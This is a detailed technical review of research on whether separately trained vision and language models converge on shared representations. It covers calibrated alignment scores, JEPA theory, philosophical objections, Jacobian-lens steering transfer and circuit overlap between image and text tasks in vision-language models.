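| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
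| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they chose either the middle or the last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. So the loss of the global trend may come from how Gröger and colleagues calibrated it. But it is too early to conclude that global similarity grows, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

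The result also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues skipped this step for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00, and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. This makes even the trend that survived calibration less secure.

They agree with Koepke and colleagues that the neighbour score tests finer detail as the collection grows. When they enlarged a set of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical score for vision-language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores for pairs of vision models fell much less, and scores for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting weights fell almost not at all. They describe the fall as "at least partly" an effect of scale, but the disagreement at fine scales is still real.

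Vision and language models disagree about which pairs of items are closer, so simply stretching one model's distances would not make them match the other's. Shi and colleagues tested whether the models rank all distances in the same order and differ only in how much they stretch the large ones. They fitted curves that convert one model's distances into the other's, and a flexible rising curve explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight line.

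### When separately trained models must agree

Huh and colleagues' argument covers one kind of idealised learner. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a more general result about joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA trains on pairs of inputs, called *positive pairs*, that the researchers have declared to be views of the same thing. It learns to give the members of a pair similar vectors, while another part of its objective stops it from giving every input the same vector.

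The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each modality shows every state in its own way, and no two states look the same. If the positive pairs in both modalities link the same states equally often, and the best solution is unique apart from rotation, then fully trained models satisfy

$$f_m(g_m(z))=Q_m\,h(z)$$

Here $z$ is a state of the world, $g_m(z)$ is how it appears in modality $m$, and $f_m$ is the trained model. The vector $h(z)$ is the same for all modalities, and $Q_m$ is a rotation. In the proof, a photograph and a caption are two labels for the same state, so if the pairs are the same, both models solve the same problem with different labels.

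For example, suppose a world has four equally common states: a beach, a boat, a kitchen and a table. Positive pairs usually link the beach with the boat and the kitchen with the table, and each model describes a state with one number. The numbers must average zero and have a fixed spread, so the model cannot give every state the same value. The best solution is 1 for the beach and boat and −1 for the kitchen and table, or the same with the signs reversed. Reversing the signs counts as a rotation because it keeps all the distances. An image model and a text model trained on these pairs must therefore arrange the states in the same way, except for a possible rotation.

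Now suppose the text model's pairs link passages by the same author, and that one author writes about beaches and kitchens while another writes about boats and tables. The text model's best solution gives 1 to the beach and kitchen and −1 to the boat and table. No rotation can turn this into the image model's arrangement, although both models have learned perfectly from their pairs.

Ordinary vision and language models break the condition about positive pairs in much this way. DINOv2 learns from different crops of one photograph, which share lighting and viewpoint, and a language model learns from the beginning of a document and its continuation, which share an author and style. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA with pairs of this kind. Any part of a vector that encodes lighting or writing style has no counterpart in the other modality, and a further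 theorem sets a minimum on the resulting mismatch. Next-token prediction also determines a model's vectors only up to a general linear map, so a rotation might not be enough to match them to another model's vectors.

Real captions break another condition because they leave things out and different scenes can have the same caption. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly.

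To test the role of positive pairs, they used text networks of nearly the same design, all trained on captions from a collection with five captions for each photograph. They then compared each network with DINOv2 on 1,000 new photographs and captions.

| Training of the text network | Score, ten neighbours |
|---|---|
| Pairs of captions of the same photograph | 0.232 |
| Pairs of fragments of one caption | 0.132 |
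| Next-token prediction on single captions | 0.122 |
| Next-token prediction on two captions of the same photograph | 0.132 |

The network in the last row, a control, also received captions of the same photograph together but gained very little from them, so the training objective mattered as well as the data. In a further experiment with video clips, alignment was highest (0.067) when the text network learned from different captions of one clip and the image network from different frames, and lowest (0.039) when both learned from parts of a single caption or frame.

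On the original Wikipedia test, a text network with 109 million weights, trained on descriptions of 940 million web images, scored 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154, which suggests that alignment does not come only from size and capability. The comparison favors the small network, though, because its training text contained a good deal of visual information, even though the network never processed an image. The images determined which descriptions belonged together, and a captioning model with access to the images wrote two of every three descriptions. In a smaller experiment, replacing these generated descriptions with a rewording of the original web text lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060.

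Balestriero and LeCun also looked for the rotation between two models without matched images and captions. They took images from one half of a collection and captions from the other, matched clusters of image vectors to clusters of caption vectors by their arrangement alone, and refined the result. They then classified each image by finding the category name nearest to its converted vector. With DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, this was correct for 83.4% of photographs in ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. This is probably the most direct evidence that separate vision and language models share an overall layout as well as some of the same neighbours. Matching clusters depends mainly on broad categories, so the result fits with a coarse overlap.

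### Similar relations and a single reality

Even perfect alignment would leave it unclear what the models represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose some state in a brain or network occurs whenever there is a dog, but also when there is a horse in poor light. The state might represent a dog and occasionally misrepresent a horse as one, or it might correctly represent "a dog or a horse in poor light". Knowing when the state occurs is not enough to decide between these. Two networks could therefore share the state, react to the same horses, and be perfectly aligned, and it would still be unclear what the state represents.

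Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what a system does with the state, such as whether it helps the system succeed at a task. Alignment scores don't measure this. They also distinguish two readings of the Platonic hypothesis. The modest reading is that models converge on similar statistics of the data they receive. The ambitious reading, which Landau and Keren object to, is that models recover the structure of reality itself.

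They suggest that Gröger and colleagues' results make the philosophical worry more concrete, since some of the apparent alignment was due to chance. But the two problems are different. Calibration removes similarity that would also appear between mismatched images and captions. If both models confuse horses with dogs in poor light, that similarity is not due to chance and would remain after calibration.

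*Reality and Practice* accepts that models are converging but offers another explanation. The mathematics in Huh and colleagues' argument compares only relations between items, and the endpoint it identifies is a table of how often things occur together in the data. It doesn't require an ideal object behind the data. The paper draws instead on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that the members of a category need only resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. On this view, images and words go together because of what people do with them, within the limits of the physical world. People both photograph and write about cakes at weddings. Two models could both place cakes near brides because of this custom, and their agreement might change if the custom did.

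Part of this dispute is about the word "reality". Huh and colleagues allow that the "platonic reality" could be the pattern of co-occurrence itself rather than a world underlying it, which is close to the relational view. They also suggest that models may resemble one another partly because researchers prefer systems that behave like people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that researchers still don't agree on what the representations are supposed to converge to, and argues that the choice of test data probably explains some of the alignment.

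Human customs are unlikely to explain all of the alignment, since captions also predicted responses to photographs in macaques, which don't share those customs. But alignment scores average over all kinds of scenes, so they can't show how much of the alignment comes from regularities of the physical world and how much from the habits of the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions.

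## Whether separate models also use their representations alike

As Landau and Keren objected, alignment scores compare how models arrange items but not how they use that arrangement. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) measured one part of that use, which is how changes to a model's activations affect its output.

### The Jacobian lens

They used the *Jacobian lens*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026. For each word, this method finds the direction in a given layer that most raises the model's tendency to output that word next or later in the text.

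A language model scores each word by taking the dot product of the final activation with that word's learned output vector. Earlier layers have no such vectors, because later layers still have to transform the activation. The *Jacobian* is a matrix that describes this transformation for small changes. Each entry measures how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the earlier activation rises slightly.

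The Jacobian differs from text to text, so the lens uses an average over many passages. Murphy and Brostow used 256 passages for most of their language models. The lens vector for word $t$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the word's output vector and $J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian. The symbol ⊤ means that the matrix is transposed, with its rows and columns swapped, which carries the output vector backwards to the earlier layer.

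Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^{\top}u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the first number in the earlier activation by 0.1 raises the word's score by 0.1. Raising the second number by 0.1 changes the final activation by (0.05, 0.2), which raises the score by 0.25. A small change of fixed length therefore raises the score most in the direction (1, 2.5).

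The lens works well within a single language model. Murphy and Brostow added a word's lens vector to the activations about halfway through each model, and in 18 of 19 models that word became the most likely of 1,500 candidates in 92–100% of cases. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating the core results of Gurnee and colleagues on another model, but describes the average Jacobian as crude and noisy. These flaws matter more for interventions than for reading activations.

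Averaging also limits what the lens can detect. If a push raises the score for "bank" in half of all texts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady over the following tokens and consistent across texts. Two models could therefore match closely through the lens but adjust to context differently.

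### Fitting a rotation on some words and testing it on others

The angle between two lens vectors predicts how much a push towards one word also raises the other. For example, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburettor". If the same pushes have side effects in the same proportions in two models, then the two sets of lens vectors differ only by a rotation and perhaps an overall change of scale.

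To look for such a rotation, Murphy and Brostow took words that both models represent as single tokens and centred each model's lens vectors by subtracting their average. They then calculated the rotation $R$ that best matches the first model's vectors to the second's. When the vectors have the same number of entries, this means minimising

$$\sum_t \left\lVert R\,v_t^{A}-v_t^{B}\right\rVert^2$$

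Otherwise, the rotation applies only to the directions that the method can match.

For example, suppose that the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "ship" point at 0, 30 and 120 degrees in model A, and at 90, 125 and 205 degrees in model B. The rotation that best maps A's vectors onto B's is about 90 degrees. If "elephant", which was not used to fit the rotation, points at 50 degrees in A, the rotation predicts that it points at 140 degrees in B. The researchers then add a vector in the predicted direction to B's activations, which is called *steering*, and check whether B becomes more likely to output "elephant".

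They compared the rotation with the best linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others, and with a rotation fitted on mismatched words. They also tried the receiving model's own lens vector, which shows how much steering is possible without any transfer.

A rotation is informative only if the angles within each model are meaningful. A network could stretch the coordinates at one layer and undo the stretch at the next, which would change the angles but not the behaviour. Most transformers prevent this because they rescale every vector to a standard length before each step, and a later linear step cannot undo a stretch followed by this rescaling. Murphy and Brostow point out that this fixes the angles within each model but does not explain why two models should have similar angles.

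### Between language models

The lens vectors of different language models form fairly similar arrangements. Across 23 models from five families, the average CKA between families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. The output vectors alone had a CKA of 0.64, which means much of the similarity is present without the Jacobian. When the researchers kept the trained output vectors but gave the layers random weights, the CKA was 0.57.

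For the steering test, they fitted rotations on 6,000 words and tested 300 others that shared no stems with them. They steered each receiving model once with the vector carried over from the other model and once with its own vector, then compared the side effects on about 2,500 other words.

| How the vector reached the receiving model | Correlation of side effects, middle layers | Correlation of side effects, late layers |
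|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The rotation's correlations are 92% as high as the linear map's, so stretching adds little. This is good evidence that the lens vectors have a similar geometry in different language models. But the 92% is relative to the linear map, not to a perfect match, and both pushes take place in the same receiving model. In a stricter test of whether models use the vectors alike, the researchers pushed each model with its own lens vectors. The side effects in the two models correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51, which is much weaker agreement.

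Ordinary activations did slightly better than lens vectors. A rotation fitted on activations gave a correlation of 0.81, and the side effects in different models correlated at 0.62 to 0.68. The lens is useful because it can give words a vector where no word tokens exist, such as in an image encoder, but it does not show a closer match between language models than their activations do.

Another experiment suggests that language models are less alike in how a concept can be changed than in how it can be detected. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They fitted linear maps between the models on neutral text, then used the maps to transfer directions for detecting and steering each concept. Detection kept 81–91% of its above-chance performance, while steering kept 44–93% of its effect,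 the smaller share in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

### Turning a dog into an elephant in half a photograph

Murphy and Brostow next transferred vectors from language models into the image encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. The encoder represents a picture as 576 patches, whose vectors do not correspond to words. The Jacobian lens can still assign each word a direction in the encoder's last layer by working back from the model's answer through the whole language part.

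The researchers fitted a rotation on 1,446 words, leaving out the names of the 12 test objects. They then subtracted the lens vector for "dog" from the one for "elephant" in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text. When they rotated the difference and added it to the patches of a dog photograph, Qwen3-VL's output identified an elephant.

In a harder version, they placed two photographs of the same kind of object side by side, changed only the patches on one side, and asked what was in each half.

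| What the researchers did to one half | Named the new object in that half only |
|---|---|
| Added a rotated vector from a language model | 92% |
| Added Qwen3-VL's own vector | 100% |
| Put in a real photograph of the new object | 90% |
| Nothing | 0.05% |

The 92% is an average over four source models, one of which was also trained on images. That model doesn't account for the result, because on whole photographs the three text-only models averaged 91%, slightly above the 87% average for all four.

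The vector does more than make the model say a particular word. The answer changed only for the altered half, so the model still kept track of where the change was. The vector also affected answers to questions that did not name the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. On questions whose answers differ between the two objects, the steered model answered as it would for a real picture of the new object 74% of the time. Writing the new object's name in the prompt instead produced such answers 17–21% of the time.

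But part of the effect is a general bias towards the new object's name. The same kind of vector, such as "elephant minus dog", made the model name the new object in 38% of unrelated photographs and 26% of plain grey images. A strong bias towards "elephant" could also affect answers about legs and wheels, so those answers don't clearly show whether the model processes the patches as it would process patches of an elephant.

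Successful steering doesn't require a close geometric match either. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes a similar transfer of emotion concepts derived from text. The transferred vectors changed the target emotion selectively, even though their cosine similarity to the receiving model's own vectors was only 0.18 to 0.29, an angle of 73 to 80 degrees. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

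Qwen3-VL had also learned from images paired with text, and its lens vectors pass through a language model. The experiment therefore shows that a text-only model's directions are compatible with a system already trained to connect pictures to words, but it is weak evidence that vision alone would lead to the same directions. A test with the image generator SDXL is also weak evidence of this. Rotated vectors made SDXL draw a different object in 55% of images, but the vectors acted on its encoding of the written prompt, not on a picture.

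### Image classifiers that trained without text

To remove this confound, Murphy and Brostow used 19 transformers trained only to sort photographs into numbered categories. Such a classifier has an output vector for each category, just as a language model has one for each word, so the lens works on both. Afterwards, they used the category names to pair the classifier's vectors with the language model's. They fitted each rotation on fewer than 600 categories and tested it on 120 others, leaving close relatives of the test categories out of the fitting.

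They paired the 19 classifiers with 23 language models, making 437 pairs. Steering worked on average in both directions in every pair. The next table shows how much the target's score rose relative to the other candidates, in *nats*. The nat is a logarithmic unit, and a rise of about 3 nats multiplies the odds by 20.

| Direction of transfer | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
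| Language model to image classifier | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Image classifier to language model | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

The match is real, since mismatched rotations had almost no effect, but it is partial. The rotated vectors were only 20–23% as strong as the receiver's own. The receiver's own vector is a high standard because the lens selects it for its average effect on the output. A rotation fitted on so few categories may also miss some of the agreement, but even the best linear map reached only 23–27%.

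In the image classifiers, about two-thirds of the target category's rise was shared by related categories. A push towards one breed of dog, for example, would mostly make the classifier favour dogs in general. The part specific to the target was 0.96 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 2.6. The target rose more than every related category in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. The classifiers and language models therefore agree fairly well on broad kinds of object but only slightly on finer distinctions, much as Koepke and colleagues found for the arrangement of photographs and captions.

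The 437 successes are not independent confirmations, because all the pairs come from the same 42 models and use the same 120 test categories. Many of the models also have similar designs and training data. The consistency still means that no single unusual model produced the result.

"Without text" is also not strictly accurate, because photographs can contain signs and printed labels. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, found that the two largest DINOv3 networks, which had trained on images without captions or category labels, grouped written words by meaning. For example, they placed many countries near their capitals. Smaller and earlier networks of this kind showed little or no such grouping, so the image classifiers, which had much smaller training sets, probably did not learn the meanings of written words. The classifiers'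 category labels are a more important link to language. The categories come from ImageNet, whose hierarchy is based on WordNet, a database of English words, so people had already divided the photographs into named categories.

### When the image network has no categories to name

Networks in the DINO family learn from images without category labels, so they have no output vectors for named objects. Murphy and Brostow added a linear classifier to each of 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 networks and trained only the classifier on ImageNet. They then used the mutual nearest-neighbour score, rescaled so that chance gives 0, to compare each network with the 23 language models on the category names.

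| Image networks | Agreement in activations | Agreement in lens vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on category labels | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 with an added classifier | 0.215 | 0.140 |

The two groups of networks agreed with language models about equally in how they arranged objects, but they differed in the directions that drive the output. In the DINO networks, agreement between lens vectors was even lower than the 0.174 that the researchers found after replacing the trained layers with random ones and fitting a new classifier. This agreement also declined as the networks became larger.

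This is the clearest evidence here that similar arrangement and similar use do not always occur together. It also limits the claim that vision and language models converge in how they use representations. Murphy and Brostow conclude that the match seems to require an "end-to-end semantic readout", meaning that the path from input to output was trained to produce meaningful categories or words.

CLIP and similar networks also fit this account. They have no fixed list of categories, so their output vectors for words come from a separate text network. When the researchers gave the image networks random weights but kept the trained text networks, the lens vectors matched one another about as well as before, so the apparent match between the image networks came from the text networks.

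The main network doesn't always have to learn from labels for its lens vectors to match those of label-trained networks. The main network of V-JEPA 2, a video model, learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of videos. Meta then froze it and trained a classifier on top, made of four attention layers and a linear layer, to recognise 174 actions such as pushing something from left to right. V-JEPA 2's lens vectors matched those of label-trained video networks about as well as those networks matched one another, and steering worked in both directions. The larger classifier may have mapped features to categories better than DINO's single linear layer could, but the networks also differ in their training and task. The comparison covered only video networks, so it doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 matches language models.

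### Visual processing or relations among the labels

A classifier and a language model could agree because they process objects alike, or only because the relations among outputs are similar in both models. For example, huskies look like malamutes, and people write about both as sled dogs. A classifier that learned the first fact and a language model that learned the second would each have similar output vectors for the two breeds, however their earlier layers processed them.

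Simple word vectors give some idea of how much the relations among words can explain. *GloVe* gives each word 300 numbers based on how often the word occurs near other words, and it has no layers that process sentences or images. Murphy and Brostow rotated GloVe vectors into Qwen3-VL's image encoder and repeated the test on whole photographs.

| Vectors rotated into Qwen3-VL | Named the new object |
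|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 51% |
| Lens vectors, with the rotation limited to 300 dimensions | 74% |
| Lens vectors, without this limit | 87% |

Word co-occurrence alone was therefore enough to change the reported object in half of the tests. Some of the lens vectors' advantage comes from having more dimensions, but they still did 23 points better than the co-occurrence vectors when both had the same number. The language models' output vectors are a stronger baseline because they come from the same models as the lens vectors. When the researchers used linear maps instead of rotations, output vectors succeeded in 78% of tests and lens vectors in 84%. Most of what transferred to Qwen3-VL was already present in the relations among output vectors, and the language model's intermediate layers added about six points.

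The experiments with DINO support the same conclusion. An image network with random layers and a trained classifier still shared more neighbours with language models than mismatched labels did (0.174 versus 0.014). A random network preserves crude information about colour and texture, which a classifier can use to learn that some categories look alike. Part of the agreement between vision and language therefore needs very little learned visual processing.

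However, when Murphy and Brostow randomised the layers of the label-trained classifiers, steering fell from 6.39 nats to 1.81, so the match depends on how the trained layers connect activations to categories as well as on the categories' output vectors. But the classifier's layers have to connect images of dogs to the dog category somehow. The Jacobian compresses all the steps between the chosen layer and the output into one matrix, so two networks could have similar matrices without carrying out similar steps.

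The results therefore support a shared representation of categories, including some of its effects on the output, more strongly than a shared way of processing images and text. The lens is also poorly suited to finding anything else, because it starts from words or category names. For example, the exact curve of an ear has no single-word name, so it gets no lens vector of its own. Even an ordinary object may need more than one word. Huang and Wang (2026) applied a version of the lens to vision-language models in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* and found that sets of words captured more of an activation than the object's name alone. For a bicycle, the set included "road", "riders" and "handle".

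A useful next test would be to rotate GloVe vectors into the image classifiers trained without text and score only distinctions between closely related labels. If the language models' lens vectors could change a classifier's answer from husky to malamute much more reliably than GloVe vectors could, broad relations among the labels would no longer be enough to explain the results.

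## The same question asked in a picture and in text

Separately trained vision and language models may differ only because their training data differ. A single vision-language model can use the same weights for a photo of bananas and a written list of them. Nikankin and colleagues identified which parts of such models are used for the picture version of a task and which for the text version, then tested whether the picture parts could replace the text parts.

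### Five tasks in two versions

They gave three models five tasks, each with an image version and a text version:

- **Counting:** how many objects of one kind appear in a picture, or in a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree"
- **Arithmetic:** the answer to a calculation with two-digit numbers, either typed or shown as a picture of the calculation in large print
- **Ordering:** the colour of, say, the third object from the left in a picture or description of four objects
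- **Factual recall:** a fact about a person or landmark, identified by a photo or by name
- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral, from a picture or a caption.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with text first and images second.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
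| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

The models did better with text in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Both exceptions involve Pixtral, which counted objects in pictures better than words in lists. Gemma-3 also shows the gap, even though its language model was trained with images from the start, so the gap does not arise only when developers add vision to a finished language model.

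Every prompt has three parts. The *data* are the image or the text that replaces it. The *question* has almost the same words in both versions. The *answer position* is the last token, where the model predicts its answer.

### Finding a circuit

A *circuit* is a small set of components that carries out a task. Here, a component is one attention head or one feed-forward neuron at one position in the prompt, so the same head counts as a different component at each position.

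To find the important components, the researchers paired each prompt with a *counterfactual*, a similar prompt with a different answer. Suppose one list has five bananas and its counterfactual has two. *D* is the model's score for "five" minus its score for "two". A component is important if replacing its activation with its value from the counterfactual would change *D* a lot.

Testing every component separately would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effect from gradients, which measure how much *D* changes when an activation rises slightly:

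$$E(u)=\left|\,(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial D_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of component $u$ for the original prompt and the counterfactual, respectively. The gradient can vary between the two prompts, so the method averages it over five inputs evenly spaced from the counterfactual to the original. For example, if a neuron's activation is 0.8 for five bananas and 0.2 for two, and the average gradient is 0.5, the neuron's importance is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.3.

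The researchers averaged these scores over many prompts and kept the highest-scoring components. They then checked the circuit's *faithfulness*, or how much of the model's preference it can produce by itself. They ran the model on new prompts, but gave every component outside the circuit its counterfactual activation:

$$F=\frac{D_{\text{circuit}}-D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}}-D_{\text{none}}}$$

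$D_{\text{full}}$ is the preference of the intact model, and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when all components have counterfactual activations. If $D_{\text{full}}$ is 4, $D_{\text{none}}$ is −4, and the circuit's preference is 2.4, its faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8. For each task, the researchers used the smallest circuit that scored above 0.8. These circuits contained on average 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images, which take up more tokens.

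### Different components

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components they have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Large circuits share some components by chance, so the researchers also measured the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes and corrected for it:

$$\text{corrected overlap}=\frac{\text{overlap}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

For example, two circuits of 100 components each that share 30 contain 170 different components in total. Their overlap is 30/170, or about 0.176. If random circuits overlap by 0.05, the corrected score is (0.176 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.13.

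The researchers then split each circuit into three parts, one for each part of the prompt. They swapped one part at a time between the image and text circuits and measured faithfulness again.

| Part of the prompt | Corrected overlap | Faithfulness after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data | almost 0% | about the same as with random components |
| Question | 12% | close to the original |
| Answer position | 38% | close to the original |

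The result for the data makes sense, since patches of colour and written words need different processing. The low overlap for the question is more surprising because the words are almost the same in both versions.

Unequal circuit sizes may explain part of the low overlap. For the ordering task, Qwen2-VL's text circuit contained 2% of the model's components and its image circuit 8%, so the overlap could not exceed 2/8, or 25%, even if the image circuit contained the whole text circuit. Correcting for chance does not remove this limit.

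### What the exchange shows

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model uses different components for pictures and text, but that these components carry out equivalent functions when the model processes the question and produces the answer. The details of the test make that conclusion less certain.

In the text version, the researchers keep the question components that were important for images active, in place of those that were important for text. These components still process the text prompt, and no activations are transferred from the image run. The exchange therefore shows that components selected for the image task also work well enough for the text task. This suggests that the model has several adequate sets of components, and that text and images can both use at least some of the same ones.

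A component may also do different things in the two runs. An attention head could copy a count from a list in the text run and an object's position from an image in the picture run. The exchange would succeed in both cases if the task only required copying. The shared function would then be copying, which is much more general than counting.

The components that the two circuits share could also account for most of their performance. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in language models copying a token from earlier in a sequence. They varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits differed, but in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups of circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. If the 12% overlap for the question includes a similar core,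 the two modalities share the components that contribute most to performance.

The same paper found that circuits can look up to 85 percentage points more accurate when a test keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component, rather than only the connections in the circuit. Nikankin and colleagues' test keeps whole components, so an exchanged component may succeed through connections it does not use for its original task. However, Bayat Makou and colleagues did not study differences between token positions, which are central to the image and text circuits.

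Another problem is that the model may not rely much on the question tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model an image of random noise but set its text tokens to the activations they would have had with the real image. The model could still answer correctly, so the text tokens contained enough visual information. But when the real image was available, the model mainly used a direct route from the image tokens. In that case, exchanging question components might do little harm because the answer position can get the information from the image tokens instead.

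Nikankin and colleagues partly account for this by comparing each exchange with an exchange of random components. A more decisive experiment would exchange only the components that the two circuits don't share. It would also insert activations from the image run into the text run to test whether later components can use them. Success would be strong evidence that separate components compute the same thing in a compatible form. The existing results support the weaker conclusion that the later stages of the two tasks are similar enough for one set of components to serve both.

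### How stable circuits are

Even two circuits for the same version of a task might not overlap much more than 12%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a closely related method finds significantly different circuits when researchers draw new examples from the same dataset. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces part of this instability to importance scores that vary from one input to another.

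The choice of components matters even more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then calculated the share of each circuit's components that appeared in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% when they counted attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, but 3.9% when they counted individual feed-forward neurons.

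Circuits made of whole blocks had an average overlap of 0.56 between different tasks, such as addition and science questions, and removing one task's circuit harmed another task about as much as it harmed its own. This apparent sharing is misleading, because many of the shared blocks probably do general work that almost any task needs. Circuits made of neurons hardly overlapped across tasks, except for two closely related sets of science questions.

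Nikankin and colleagues measured overlap for individual neurons and for whole attention heads, then averaged the two scores. Their score for the question is low partly because they used units as small as single neurons. However, they averaged importance over many prompts, which should make their circuits more stable than circuits from single examples.

The missing comparison is between two text circuits found from separate halves of the text prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this kind of comparison in Gemma-3-12B, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied. The circuits for any two of its text-grading tasks shared about half or more of their components, and circuits from two halves of one task overlapped at least as much. Those figures come from different tasks and a different selection of components, so they cannot be compared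 directly with the 12% overlap between text and images. But that 12% would be much better evidence of separate parts if two halves of the text counting task overlapped by 60% at the question than if they overlapped by 15%.

### Speech and text

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on two models that accept text and audio. It compared written sentences with recordings of the same kind of sentence and again exchanged parts of the circuits.

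The overlap was much higher than for pictures, ranging from 0.54 to 0.68 at the question and from 0.66 to 0.89 at the answer position. This may be because a recorded sentence contains the same words as a written one, while a photo of bananas contains no words. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so comparing their figures does not isolate the effect of modality.

One model's text and audio circuits for processing the data had almost no overlap, but Ultravox's had an overlap of over 0.40. Exchanging these components between text and audio still reduced performance to near chance. Ultravox therefore seems to use many of the same components for both kinds of data, but in different combinations.

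Cho and colleagues also gave the models text and audio that contradicted each other. The intact models' answers followed the audio in 18–44% of cases, compared with 67–95% after the researchers removed the text circuit. The models could still use audio after losing much of what they used to process text, much as the two patients with severe aphasia could still solve visual puzzles.

### Feeding later activations back

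If the question and answer stages are similar for images and text, the accuracy gap probably comes from how the models process the image or text itself. Nikankin and colleagues compared each image token with every token in the matching text and recorded the highest similarity. Image tokens became more like text tokens in later layers, but by then much of their information had moved to the question and answer positions.

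The researchers tried to make the more text-like activations available in earlier layers, using a method called *back-patching*. They ran a model on an image and recorded the image tokens' activations in a later layer. Then they ran the model on the image again, replacing those tokens' activations in an earlier layer with the recorded ones. The best setting for counting in Gemma-3 was to move activations from around layer 36 to around layer 5.

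Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed 32% of the gap with text. Pixtral's accuracy on sentiment rose by 17.8 points, while Qwen2-VL's accuracy on factual recall rose by only 0.3.

These figures are for the best setting the researchers found. In a model with 40 layers, their search would cover 19 source layers, 21 destination layers and three window sizes, or 1,197 combinations. The best of so many combinations will look good partly by luck, especially on small tests such as the 245 sentiment images. A real benefit is more likely given the gains of 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from a standard visual test, although the researchers searched for the best setting there too.

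Whether back-patching works by making images more like text is less clear, because giving tokens a second pass through some of the layers also adds computation. To test whether the extra computation explains the improvement, the researchers applied the same procedure to text prompts, which are already in text format. It helped text less than images in about 79% of cases, but text accuracy was often close to its maximum. Qwen2-VL already got 99.2% of the written arithmetic right, so it could gain at most 0.8 points, compared with 32.4 on the image version. A fairer control would use text questions that are as hard for the model as the images.

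*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) complicates the explanation further with experiments on PaliGemma, a smaller vision-language model with 18 layers. Inserting image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the opposite direction from back-patching, barely changed the model's predictions. Its image tokens evidently need little further processing in the language model, so moving their later activations to earlier layers should have little effect.

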